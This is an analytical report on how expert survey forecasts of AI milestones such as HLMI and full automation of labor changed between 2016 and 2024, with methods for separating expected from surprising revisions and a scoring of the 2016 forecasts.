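# How much of recent AI progress did experts foresee? Evidence from changes in their forecasts

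## What the expert surveys ask

In expert forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), people who work in the field estimate when machines will be able to do particular things, such as write a good high-school history essay, fold laundry, or do every job. Researchers have collected such estimates since at least 2009. Since 2016, one team has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, which makes it possible to see how much the answers have changed.

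Suppose a group of experts said in 2022 that some capability was ten years away, and in 2024 that it was five years away. The expected wait fell by five years. Two of those years had simply passed, as the experts would have expected, but the other three came from an unforeseen change in their forecast date, from 2032 to 2029. How much of recent AI progress counts as foreseen depends a good deal on what the researchers asked and how they combined thousands of answers into one date.

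### Who answers

Most of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She describes its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. Her team writes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation, and anyone on a paper's author list is eligible.

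Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results of the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people replied. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, found 20,066 email addresses and got 2,778 replies, which is 15% of the addresses that worked. The team ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%, and that 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

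With response rates like these, the people who reply may differ from those who don't. In 2023 the team offered each respondent $50 and described the subject only vaguely, as "the future of AI progress". They also looked up non-respondents where they could. AI Impacts found that people who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the usual rate. Because this group expects advanced AI sooner than others do, having fewer of them makes the survey's dates a little late. Portfolio reports another warning from the 2024 round: researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the team draws its names. That could matter for a question about surprise, since those researchers see new systems first.

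Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill. That description seems right, since only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human machines.

### What counts as arrival

In each question, respondents read a description of an AI capability, called a milestone, and forecast when it will be achieved. The 2023 milestones included 39 narrow tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch and beating the best human players of the video game StarCraft 2 using only video of the screen. Each respondent got four of these tasks at random, so each task received about 250 estimates.

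For the narrow tasks, the survey asks when each one will become "feasible", meaning that at least one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try, whether or not any laboratory chooses to. This makes the forecasts harder to check later, because a task can become feasible before anyone publicly demonstrates a machine doing it.

Two broader milestones get most of the attention. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions leave out work where being human is the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption.

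In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The gap exceeded sixty years in each of the first three rounds, and Portfolio reports a gap of 56 years in the fourth. Yet FAOL ought to come at about the same time as HLMI or before it, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would remain out of reach. Individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves, since different people answered the two questions (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL in 2023).

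Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. They point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question comes at the end of a series, after respondents have estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated and have tried to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate might well lead them to give a later date. Neither difference seems likely to explain a 69-year gap, and the safer conclusion is that many respondents have no settled view about the distant milestones.

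### Two ways of asking

The team asks every timing question in one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents say in how many years the milestone will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, they estimate the chance that it will be feasible within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For HLMI, the last figure is 40 years, which was a mistake in an earlier survey that the team has kept so that the rounds stay comparable. The team assigns each respondent one form at random, with equal odds, for the whole survey.

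The two forms should give the same results, but they don't. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw 2023 answers. Respondents asked when HLMI would reach a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years, while those asked for its chance within 40 years gave a median of 50%. After curve-fitting and averaging, the fixed-probabilities answers put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, and the fixed-years answers put it 34 years away. The same thing happens with nearer and more concrete milestones. About 85% of respondents asked when automating retail sales would reach a 50% chance named 2043 or earlier, but the median answer for the chance by 2043 was only 50%.

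Respondents were randomly assigned to the two forms, so the difference must come from the wording. Grace and colleagues do not explain why the wording has this effect. One plausible guess is that asking for the year of a 90% chance assumes the event will happen, so a doubter has to type "never" to object, whereas on the fixed-years form a doubter can simply enter a low probability. The published dates combine both forms in roughly equal parts. The 2047 date for HLMI therefore falls between the answers of two groups, one at about 2040 and the other at about 2057 (own arithmetic).

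### From three answers to one date

Each respondent supplies only three points, so the team fits a gamma distribution to them to get a chance for every year. This is a lopsided bell curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right, which suits waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers. The shape k sets how lopsided the curve is, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. The curve's height t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), and F(t), the share of its area to the left of t, is the fitted chance that the milestone will have arrived by then.

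Take someone who gives the median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI in 2023: a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The fitting procedure looks for the k and θ that make the squared misses as small as possible:

(F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years come close, giving 10%, 50% and 88% (own arithmetic). The last figure is slightly off because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three.

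The miss hardly matters for this person, but it does for others. Adamczewski found that when the curve cannot match all three answers, this way of scoring misses tends to fit two of them closely and the third poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance at 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. He judges more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. When he replaced the gamma distributions with curves of his own design that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

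Combining the curves is the more debatable step. For each calendar year, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) averages the probabilities from all respondents' fitted curves. It calls the resulting curve the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which this curve crosses 50%. If three respondents' curves stand at 95%, 45% and 10% in 2047, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2047, although one respondent is nearly certain the event will have happened by then and another thinks it very unlikely.

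Averaging the years people gave would be misleading, because a few entered enormous numbers. For the question about a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was 1,310 years and the median was 20. Averaging chances limits the influence of such answers, since each chance must lie between zero and one. However, people who think the milestone very remote still keep the average low for centuries, and on the team's method the forecast for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843.

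### What a different method does to the date

Adamczewski's report, which AI Impacts announced in December 2024, shows how much the headline result depends on choices like these. Besides using new curves, he made two changes that affect the numbers. He used the median chance in each year instead of the mean. He also merged HLMI and FAOL, treating them as two wordings of one question, and resampled the FAOL answers so that each wording carried equal weight. The table gives the years in which the combined chance reaches 20%, 50% and 80%, all calculated from the same 2023 answers.

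| Milestone and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, new curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL figure of 2110 is what Adamczewski gets when he reruns the original method. The published paper has 2116.)

The 50% date for human-level AI moves from 2047 to 2073 with no new respondents. Nearly all of that shift comes from merging HLMI and FAOL, since Adamczewski notes that his other changes barely move the 50% date for either one separately. Using the median narrows the forecast, making the early dates later and the late dates earlier.

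Adamczewski favors merging partly because a single date would stop readers from picking between the two. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only HLMI, the earlier and more exciting one. But neither group gave the merged date of 2073, and merging hides the most awkward fact in the data, the gap between the two groups' answers. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement and very low confidence in the merged median. He is much surer that any summary should show how widely the experts disagree, and he seems right. On his merged curves, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. For FAOL in 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and 100% with few in between, so an average of 50% would match almost nobody's answer.

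The surveys can still be used to measure change. If a method makes every date too late by a similar amount, subtracting one round from another removes most of the error, provided the method stays the same. The questions are almost identical from round to round, and the small differences in method look harmless. In 2022, for instance, the team replaced "never" with the largest number any other respondent had given. In 2023 they replaced it with 100 million years, but they report that the exact figure does not affect that year's results.

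### Comparing one round with the next

Each round goes to a new list of authors, so the series is a repeated cross-section, in which a fresh sample answers the same questions each time. In a matched panel, the same people answer the questions again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists one such project among the major surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

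The difference affects what the surveys can show about surprise. When the forecast date moves earlier in a matched panel, some respondents must have changed their minds. In a repeated cross-section, they may have, or the new sample may include more people who already expected the earlier date. The second possibility is worth checking because machine learning has grown fast and the people publishing in it change. Grace and colleagues checked the effect of expanding from two venues to six in 2023. The 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the whole sample, so the added venues are unlikely to have caused any large shift. This check can't show what any particular researcher thought a year earlier, so the surveys can show how surprised the field was as a whole but not how surprised individual researchers were.

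A forecast revision is the change in a forecast between two survey rounds, while a forecast error is the difference between a forecast and what happened. In the opening example, the experts revised their date by three years, from 2032 to 2029. If the capability arrives in 2026, the first forecast was six years too late and the second three years too late, so the revision was in the right direction but too small. If it arrives in 2035, the first forecast was closer and the experts revised in the wrong direction. The experts would have been surprised by the same three years in both cases, but their surprise would have been mistaken in the second.

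Researchers can measure a revision as soon as the second survey round is complete, even for HLMI, which has not arrived. To calculate an error, they have to wait until the event happens and someone decides that a machine has met the description. Even then, one late or early arrival is little evidence of bias, because a respondent who gives a 50% chance by 2032 also gives a 50% chance that it takes longer. Researchers need a good number of milestones to tell a biased group of forecasters from an unlucky one.

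## How a change in a forecast is split into expected and surprising parts

In the surveys' combined forecasts, the wait until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Portfolio correctly reports this 27-year drop, but eight of those years are just the time that passed between the surveys. The other 19 come from the forecast date moving from 2061 to 2042.

The same subtraction works for any pair of surveys. Suppose a survey at time t₀ gives the date M₀, and another survey D years later gives M₁. The first answer already implied that the remaining time would fall by D, so D is the expected part. The surprising part is S = M₀ − M₁, and the total fall is D + S. (The formulas and worked examples here are own arithmetic and come from no source.)

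If experts say in 2020 that a milestone will arrive in 2030, and in 2022 that it will arrive in 2027, then D is two years and S is three years.

If the experts treat their forecast as a single certain date, the expected part is D however they think progress will unfold. Someone who in 2020 forecasts the milestone for 2030 expects it to be eight years away in 2022, even if they expect almost no progress until 2029 and then a sudden breakthrough.

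D is rarely a whole number. Grace and colleagues collected the 2022 answers between June 12 and August 3 and the 2023 answers between October 5 and 24. The midpoints of the two rounds are about 1.3 years apart, while AI Impacts puts the gap at fourteen months, roughly the time from the end of the first round to the start of the second. Published dates are also in whole years. These details matter little for a revision of a decade or more, but they can noticeably change the result when the revision is only about a year.

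### From years to progress

Two of the five lost years were expected, so the experts may have foreseen 40% of what AI systems gained between 2020 and 2022. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because the new date of 2027 also depends on how fast the experts think progress will be after 2022.

The simplest way to convert years into progress is a linear model, in which a single measure of capability rises at a constant pace and the milestone arrives when that measure reaches a fixed threshold. If one unit is the yearly gain that experts expected in 2020, the threshold is ten units above the 2020 level, and the experts expected AI systems to gain two units by 2022. The foreseen share is two divided by the number of units the systems actually gained by then. The two survey dates aren't enough to determine that number.

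One possibility is that AI systems make a one-off gain, perhaps from a better training method, and progress then continues at the old pace of one unit a year. If the milestone is five years away in 2022, five units remain, so the systems must have gained five units since 2020. The experts foresaw two of the five, or 40%. For any one-off gain, the share foreseen is D/(D + S).

Alternatively, the experts may have misjudged the pace from the start. They thought the ten units would take ten years, and they now think the whole distance takes seven. The true pace was therefore about 1.43 units a year, or 2.86 units by 2022. The experts expected two units by then, which is 70% of that progress. In general, the share foreseen is (M₁ − t₀)/(M₀ − t₀), the new estimate of the whole wait divided by the old one.

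Alternatively, AI systems may have gained exactly the two units that the experts expected. Perhaps companies announced much bigger budgets shortly before the second survey, and the experts now think that the remaining eight units will take only five years, at 1.6 units a year. In that case the experts foresaw 100% of the progress up to 2022, and were surprised by news about the years ahead.

The same two dates are therefore compatible with a foreseen share of 40%, 70% or 100%. For the HLMI dates from 2016 and 2024, the three formulas give 30%, 58% and 100%, a range too wide to be very useful.

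Mixed cases can fall outside the range. If the experts think a burst of progress is over and the pace will now drop to 0.8 units a year, a forecast of 2027 means that only four units remain in 2022. AI systems must then have gained six, and the foreseen share is 33%. The share is above 100% when AI systems gained less than the experts expected. The experts may still move their date earlier in that case, if they now expect much faster progress. For example, a gain of 1.5 units, followed by 1.7 units a year, also leads to 2027, and the share is 133%.

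More forecasts of the same milestone don't help much to explain why the forecast dates moved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and treats the agreement as strengthening the signal. The agreement does make a fluke in any one survey a less likely explanation. But a one-off gain, a misjudged pace and a better outlook would each move all of these forecasts earlier, so their agreement doesn't show which of the three happened.

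Another weakness of the misjudged-pace formula is that it depends on how far away the dates are as well as how much they moved. Adamczewski found that choices about how to combine the answers can shift a survey's date by decades. Suppose such a choice moves both dates in the example ten years later, to 2040 and 2037. The one-off-gain formula still gives 40%, because the revision is still three years, but the misjudged-pace formula now gives 17/20, or 85%, instead of 70%. Using the same method in every round protects the estimate of S, but not a share that uses the whole remaining time.

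### What several milestones can add

Forecasts for several milestones at different distances can distinguish between explanations that fit the forecast for a single milestone equally well. If the pace of progress stays the same, a one-off gain of three units brings every milestone that AI systems have yet to reach forward by three years. A faster pace brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones, because there is more distance left to cover at the new speed. The table shows the dates experts would give in 2022 for three milestones under each explanation. All three explanations give the same date for the milestone that experts first expected in 2030.

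| Date given in 2020 | One-off gain | Pace misjudged from the start | Faster pace from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2023.0 | 2024.2 | 2024.5 |
| 2030 | 2027.0 | 2027.0 | 2027.0 |
| 2040 | 2037.0 | 2034.0 | 2033.3 |

To put this in a formula, let v₀ be the pace that the experts expected in the first survey, v₁ the pace that they expect in the second survey for the years ahead, and u the unexpected gain between the two. According to the first forecast, the time left at the second survey should have been M₀ − t₀ − D, and the distance left should have been v₀ times that. The unexpected gain shortens the distance by u. At the new pace, the experts therefore expect the milestone to take another

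[v₀(M₀ − t₀ − D) − u] / v₁ years.

The surprise is the time that should have been left minus the time that is left:

S = (1 − v₀/v₁)(M₀ − t₀ − D) + u/v₁

This is the equation of a straight line. Each milestone is one point, with M₀ − t₀ − D on the horizontal axis and the revision S on the vertical axis. The slope of the line through the points is 1 − v₀/v₁, which gives the change of pace. The vertical intercept is u/v₁, which is the unexpected gain measured in years at the new pace.

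In the example, a one-off gain produces a flat line at three years. A pace misjudged from the start gives a slope of 0.3 and an intercept of 0.6 years, and a faster pace from 2022 gives a slope of 0.375 and an intercept of zero. If the slope is b and the intercept is a, the foreseen share is

D / (D + a/(1 − b)).

Substituting the three pairs of numbers gives 40%, 70% and 100%. The units of capability cancel out, so using the method doesn't require defining them.

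How well this method works depends on how noisy the revisions are. Grace and colleagues report that revisions for the 32 narrow tasks on both the 2022 and 2023 lists had a standard deviation of 2.0 years. Suppose a researcher has 32 milestones whose revisions have that much random scatter, and whose remaining times average eight years with a standard deviation of four. The standard error would then be about 0.09 for the slope and 0.8 years for the intercept. A slope of 0.3 would be more than three standard errors from a flat line, so the researcher could usually tell a one-off gain from a change of pace.

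It would be much harder to tell whether the faster pace began before the second survey or the experts only expected it to begin afterward. The two explanations differ by 0.075 in the slope and 0.6 years in the intercept, both less than one standard error. Yet the first implies that the experts foresaw 70% of the progress, and the second that they foresaw all of it. A survey with a few dozen milestones probably couldn't settle the question, even if every assumption of the model held.

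### What the straight line assumes

The method puts all the milestones on one scale, so a gain in one area brings all of them closer. AI progress is often more uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, AI models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That would have brought a milestone about arithmetic much closer, but presumably not one about folding laundry.

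The survey answers also look uneven across tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. If all the tasks shared one scale, an unexpected gain together with a faster pace would have moved every date earlier. Sampling noise may explain some of the 11 exceptions, but probably not all of them.

Uneven progress can also distort the slope. Suppose most near milestones involve text and code, and most distant ones involve physical work. An unexpected gain that affects only text and code would bring the near dates forward and leave the distant ones unchanged. The line would slope downward, and the formula would imply that experts now expect slower progress, even though the pace had not changed. Drawing separate lines for text and for robotics would avoid this mistake but leave fewer points on each line.

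The next assumption is that progress keeps a constant pace. AI researchers mostly report acceleration. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Grace and colleagues still use a constant pace for one projection. They asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their area had come since they started, and extended that pace forward, "ignoring acceleration". The median projection was 19 years to human level, compared with 24 years when the survey asked about HLMI directly. This is a little odd, because people who expect acceleration should give a shorter time than a constant pace implies. One likely reason is that HLMI requires machines to do every task, while the projection covers only the respondent's own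 area.

Acceleration doesn't change the split when progress is measured in years, but it can have a large effect when those years are converted into capability. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every two years, so experts in 2020 expect it to rise from 1 to 2 by 2022. If AI systems in 2022 turn out to be three years ahead of this schedule, they score about 5.7. The experts expected a gain of 1 and the actual gain was 4.7, so they foresaw 21% of it. If progress is measured in doublings instead, the experts expected one and got two and a half, so they foresaw 40% of it.

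I see no general rule for choosing the right scale. But the linear model works only on a scale where the experts expected steady progress, which in this example is a reason to count doublings.

 Other scales may be better for other purposes, so anyone who quotes a foreseen share should say which scale it uses.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the trend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents AI capabilities as exponential, with the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete doubling every seven months over 2019–2025. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) tests three versions of a different model and gets by far the lowest error from a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. This is weak evidence against exponential growth, because the researchers measured the error on the same data they used to fit the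 curves, and they acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless there are significant breakthroughs. But if they are right, a milestone above the plateau has no arrival date, and a straight line through the revisions would be a poor guide to distant milestones.

*The economic alignment problem* also says that people tend to expect change to be linear when it is exponential. The remark is about people in general, but an example shows how this mistake would affect forecasts if AI experts made it. The measure doubles every two years and reaches the threshold of 32 in 2030. A forecaster who extended the current rate of growth in a straight line would give a date of 2109 in 2020, 2065 in 2022 and 2044 in 2024. Each revision would move the date decades earlier because the forecaster had misjudged the pace from the start, and each new forecast would repeat the mistake.

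It is hard to keep a threshold fixed, because people have to decide what counts as meeting its description. Levermore (2023), who checked the 2016 survey's forecasts against later events, calls his own judgments "somewhat subjective". Respondents face the same difficulty, and they may become more demanding as AI systems improve. Suppose a one-off gain brings the threshold three units closer, but the experts also raise their standard by one unit. They then move their date by only two years. The one-off-gain formula gives a foreseen share of 50% instead of the correct 40%, so the experts look less surprised than they were.

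Milestones that AI systems have already reached cause a related problem. Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks on the list, including any they thought AI had already achieved. The fitted gamma curves start at the time of the survey, so the 50% date always lies in the future, even for a task that a machine did last year. In the example, a gain of three units would carry AI systems past a milestone that the experts had expected in 2024. The 2022 survey cannot return a date before 2022, so it can show a revision of at most two years for that milestone. Near milestones like this one lower the left end of the line, which makes a one-off gain look partly like a faster pace. A researcher can leave these milestones out, but must first decide which ones AI systems have already reached.

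Finally, the method works only if the errors in the dates are independent of one another, and they aren't. If the second survey's sample happens to be more optimistic about AI in general, all the dates move earlier together, and the line can't distinguish that shift from one caused by real news. Adding milestones doesn't help, because the same people answer the questions about them.

The old date, M₀, appears on both axes, which creates a less obvious problem. If chance makes M₀ two years too late for some milestone, its remaining time and its revision both come out two years too large, so its point moves up and to the right. Enough of these errors will tilt a flat line upward. Suppose the true remaining times average eight years with a standard deviation of four, the old dates have random errors with a standard deviation of two, and the only real change was a one-off gain of three years.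 The fitted slope would be about 0.2 instead of zero, the intercept about 1.4 years instead of three, and the foreseen share 53% instead of 40%.

This error matters most when the first sample is small. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists only 352 respondents for the 2016 round. One remedy is to divide the first round's respondents into two random halves, calculate M₀ for each half, and use one set of dates to correct for the noise in the other. That would remove the error specific to each half, but not a bias that both share.

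### When an unchanged date is a surprise

So far, the experts in the example have each given a single date with certainty. Real respondents give probabilities, and the published 50% date is the median of their combined forecast. We should sometimes expect this median to change even when nothing surprising happens.

The clearest case is a milestone with the same chance of arriving every year. If that chance is 6.7%, the median is ten years away, so experts asked in 2020 say 2030. Suppose the milestone hasn't arrived by 2022 and the experts have learned nothing else. The chance is still 6.7% a year, so the median is still ten years away, and the forecast date has moved later by the full D, to 2032.

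Experts who think the breakthrough could come in any year with equal chance should expect the remaining time to stay the same until it happens. A forecaster who says "ten years away" in every survey therefore isn't necessarily being evasive. If experts with this view said 2030 in 2020 and repeat that date in 2022, they have become more optimistic by two years, because they would have expected to say 2032. If they say 2027 instead, their surprise is five years, rather than the three it would be if they had expected the date to stay at 2030, and none of the fall in remaining time was expected.

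Most forecasts probably fall between certainty about the date and a constant yearly chance of arrival. For example, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5, like the one fitted earlier to the typical 2023 respondent, gives a 7.5% chance of arrival in the first two years if it is scaled so that the median is ten years away. If the milestone doesn't arrive in that time, the median moves from 2030 to about 2030.9, so an answer of 2027 represents a surprise of 3.9 years.

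Anyone with the full curve from the first survey can make this correction by removing the part before the second survey, scaling up the rest so that it again adds to 100%, and finding the new median. A quick estimate of the correction is half the chance of arrival between the surveys, divided by the yearly chance around the old median date. In the gamma example, that is 3.75% divided by about 4.4%, or a little under a year. The correction is small when the surveys are close together and the milestone is far off. For example, in the 2022 combined forecast, the chance of HLMI didn't reach 10% until 2029, so the experts learned very little from the fact that it hadn't arrived by October 2023.

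The baseline is simpler for the probability of arrival by a fixed date. In the constant-chance example, the experts in 2020 give a 50% chance of arrival by 2030. There is a 13% chance that the milestone arrives within two years, which raises the probability to 100%. If it doesn't arrive by then (an 87% chance), the probability of arrival by 2030 falls to about 43%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by their chances, is 50%, the same as the original forecast. This holds for any consistent forecast, whatever its shape, and tests of whether revisions are predictable rely on it.

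The median date moves later in this example because we look only at the outcome in which the milestone hasn't arrived. The same thing can happen with a long list of milestones if the researchers drop each one when a machine achieves it. This removes the milestones that came early, so those that remain are disproportionately the ones running late. Their average date should move later even if the original forecasts were well judged. If the dates stay the same, AI may therefore have progressed somewhat faster than the forecasters expected.

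### The foreseen share for test scores

Forecasts of test scores avoid several of these problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems, and forecasters can be asked for the best score on a given day. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews one survey of this kind, by AI Digest, in which about half the questions are about benchmarks related to AI research and development. Once the day arrives, the foreseen share is

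(forecast − starting score) / (result − starting score).

Suppose the best system scores 20% today, forecasters expect 40% in a year, and the result is 70%. They expected a gain of 20 points and the actual gain was 50, so they foresaw 20/50, or 40%, of the progress. This is the same ratio as in the linear model, with points in place of units of capability. But here we can observe the actual gain directly, so the ratio doesn't depend on expectations about later progress. It is also based on a forecast error, not a revision, so it shows whether the forecasters were wrong.

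The foreseen share also depends on the choice of scale, particularly near the top of a test. Suppose the starting score is 50%, the forecast is 80% and the result is 95%. In percentage points, the forecasters foresaw 30 of the 45 points gained, or 67%. But the last few problems on a test may be much harder than the rest, and a gain from 80% to 95% removes three quarters of the remaining errors. A common alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the foreseen share is 47%. Neither figure is the true one, but a large difference between them is a sign that the test's ceiling is affecting the result.

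The starting score also needs checking. If forecasters in the first example believed that the best score was 20%, but an AI system had already reached 30%, part of the gain they predicted had happened before they made the forecast. Measured from 30%, the actual gain was 40 points, of which they foresaw only 10, or 25%.

The ratio becomes unstable when there is little progress. If forecasters expect a gain of two points and the actual gain is one, the foreseen share is 200%, although they missed by only one point. Averaging that with the 40% from the first example gives 120%, which suggests that the forecasters expected too much progress overall. Adding up the gains before dividing works better. The forecasters expected 22 points across the two tests and the actual gain was 51, so they foresaw 43%. This assumes that a point means about the same on each test, which is questionable, but it prevents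 a test with almost no progress from dominating the result.

The foreseen share also uses only the central forecast. If two forecasters predict 40% and the result is 70%, both have a foreseen share of 40%, but one who gave a range of 35% to 45% made a much worse mistake than one who gave a range of 20% to 75%.

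## The 2016 forecasts and how they turned out

The first Expert Survey on Progress in AI ran in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied, or 21%. All had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML conferences. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. It gave FAOL a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74.

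Nobody can check those distant dates yet, so tests of the 2016 forecasts rely on the survey's 32 narrow tasks. The combined forecast put 20 of them within ten years. In that forecast, AI would beat the best Angry Birds players in three years, fold laundry as well as a shop employee in about six, and write a good high-school history essay in about ten. It would write a bestselling novel in 33 years and routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 43. As few as 24 people forecast some tasks, and about half of them answered each form of the question, so some medians rest on roughly a dozen answers.

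### The count in early 2023

Patrick Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts in February 2023. Outsiders can't observe whether a task is feasible, so he looked for public demonstrations. The survey's definition of feasibility gives a laboratory a year to do the work, so he compared what respondents thought would be feasible five and a half years after the survey with what AI systems had publicly done after six and a half. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the earliest date on the other form was 2026.

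Levermore estimated from the median answers that the experts had expected AI to reach about nine milestones by then. He judged that it had reached ten, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The ten were grouping unfamiliar images into classes, showing a filmed scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, learning to sort long lists, writing simple Python programs, answering three kinds of factual question, explaining moves in computer games, and winning at poker.

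The interval is wide because many of the milestones are hard to judge. Levermore ruled that AI had not yet outperformed professional testers on all Atari games, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts that milestone as reached in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57. No AI system had beaten the best human players at Angry Birds, but academic teams with modest computing resources had won most years of the annual AI competition, and a large laboratory might have succeeded if it had tried. Levermore expects that his count is too low because he relied on public results.

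### What a Brier score of 0.21 is worth

Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability forecast for each event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a milestone a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it arrives and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

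The experts' forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better. Levermore tested whether they had been too cautious or too bold by lengthening or shortening all their predicted waits and rescoring them. Multiplying the waits by 1.5 gave a score of 0.26 (he gives 0.27 in one place), and dividing them by 1.5 gave 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 also made the score worse in both directions. He concludes that the experts were "in general pretty accurate".

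That seems too generous. Someone who had known only that AI would reach ten of the 32 milestones, and had given each one a 10 in 32 chance, would also have scored 0.21 (own arithmetic). The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because nobody knew the total in 2016 and getting it about right is an achievement. But their score is almost no evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Levermore did find that they beat a random shuffle of their own forecasts, which scored 0.31. However, he tried only one shuffle, and a shuffle still contains confident forecasts, which worsen the score considerably when they are assigned to the wrong tasks.

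His method is also rough. If respondents gave a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten, he counted them as giving 10% at five and a half years. He thinks this rounding is unfair to the experts, but drawing straight lines between their three answers gives a score of 0.22, so the rounding seems not to have hurt them (own arithmetic). On the same basis, the forecasts score 0.23 if every wait is 1.5 times longer and 0.25 if it is 1.5 times shorter. The experts' actual forecasts still score best, but their lead over the version with longer waits is too small to mean much.

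The judgment on a single disputed milestone can change the score by more than that lead. Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks. If he had decided otherwise, his method would have given the experts a Brier score of 0.24 instead of 0.21. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored his own one-year predictions about AI at 0.22 and called that "slightly better than chance but not great". He was forecasting different events, so the two scores can't be used to rank him against the survey's experts, but his description would suit their result too.

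### Errors that cancel

The respondents gave eight milestones at least an even chance of being reached by the date that Levermore used. AI reached four of them but missed StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. The proportion reached suggests good calibration, but the specific misses weaken that impression. AI also reached six milestones that the experts had thought unlikely by then, four of which involved answering questions, explaining things or writing code.

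Levermore noticed this pattern too, and says that AI progressed faster than the experts predicted in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The table quantifies the pattern. Each expected figure is the sum of the probabilities of the milestones in that field, interpolated linearly between the median answers. These calculations and the grouping into fields are this report's own. The last column uses Levermore's judgments.

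| Field | Milestones | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, question answering and code | 8 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Translation and speech | 6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mathematics, physics and music | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

The experts' forecast of the total number of milestones was off by less than one. But they expected about four too few in text and code and about two too many in games, and errors like these mostly cancel out in the total. Added up regardless of direction, the gaps come to 8.6 milestones, nearly as many as AI reached altogether. The evidence on robotics is weaker than Levermore's remark suggests, because the experts expected fewer than one of the three robotics milestones by then, so it is not very surprising that AI reached none.

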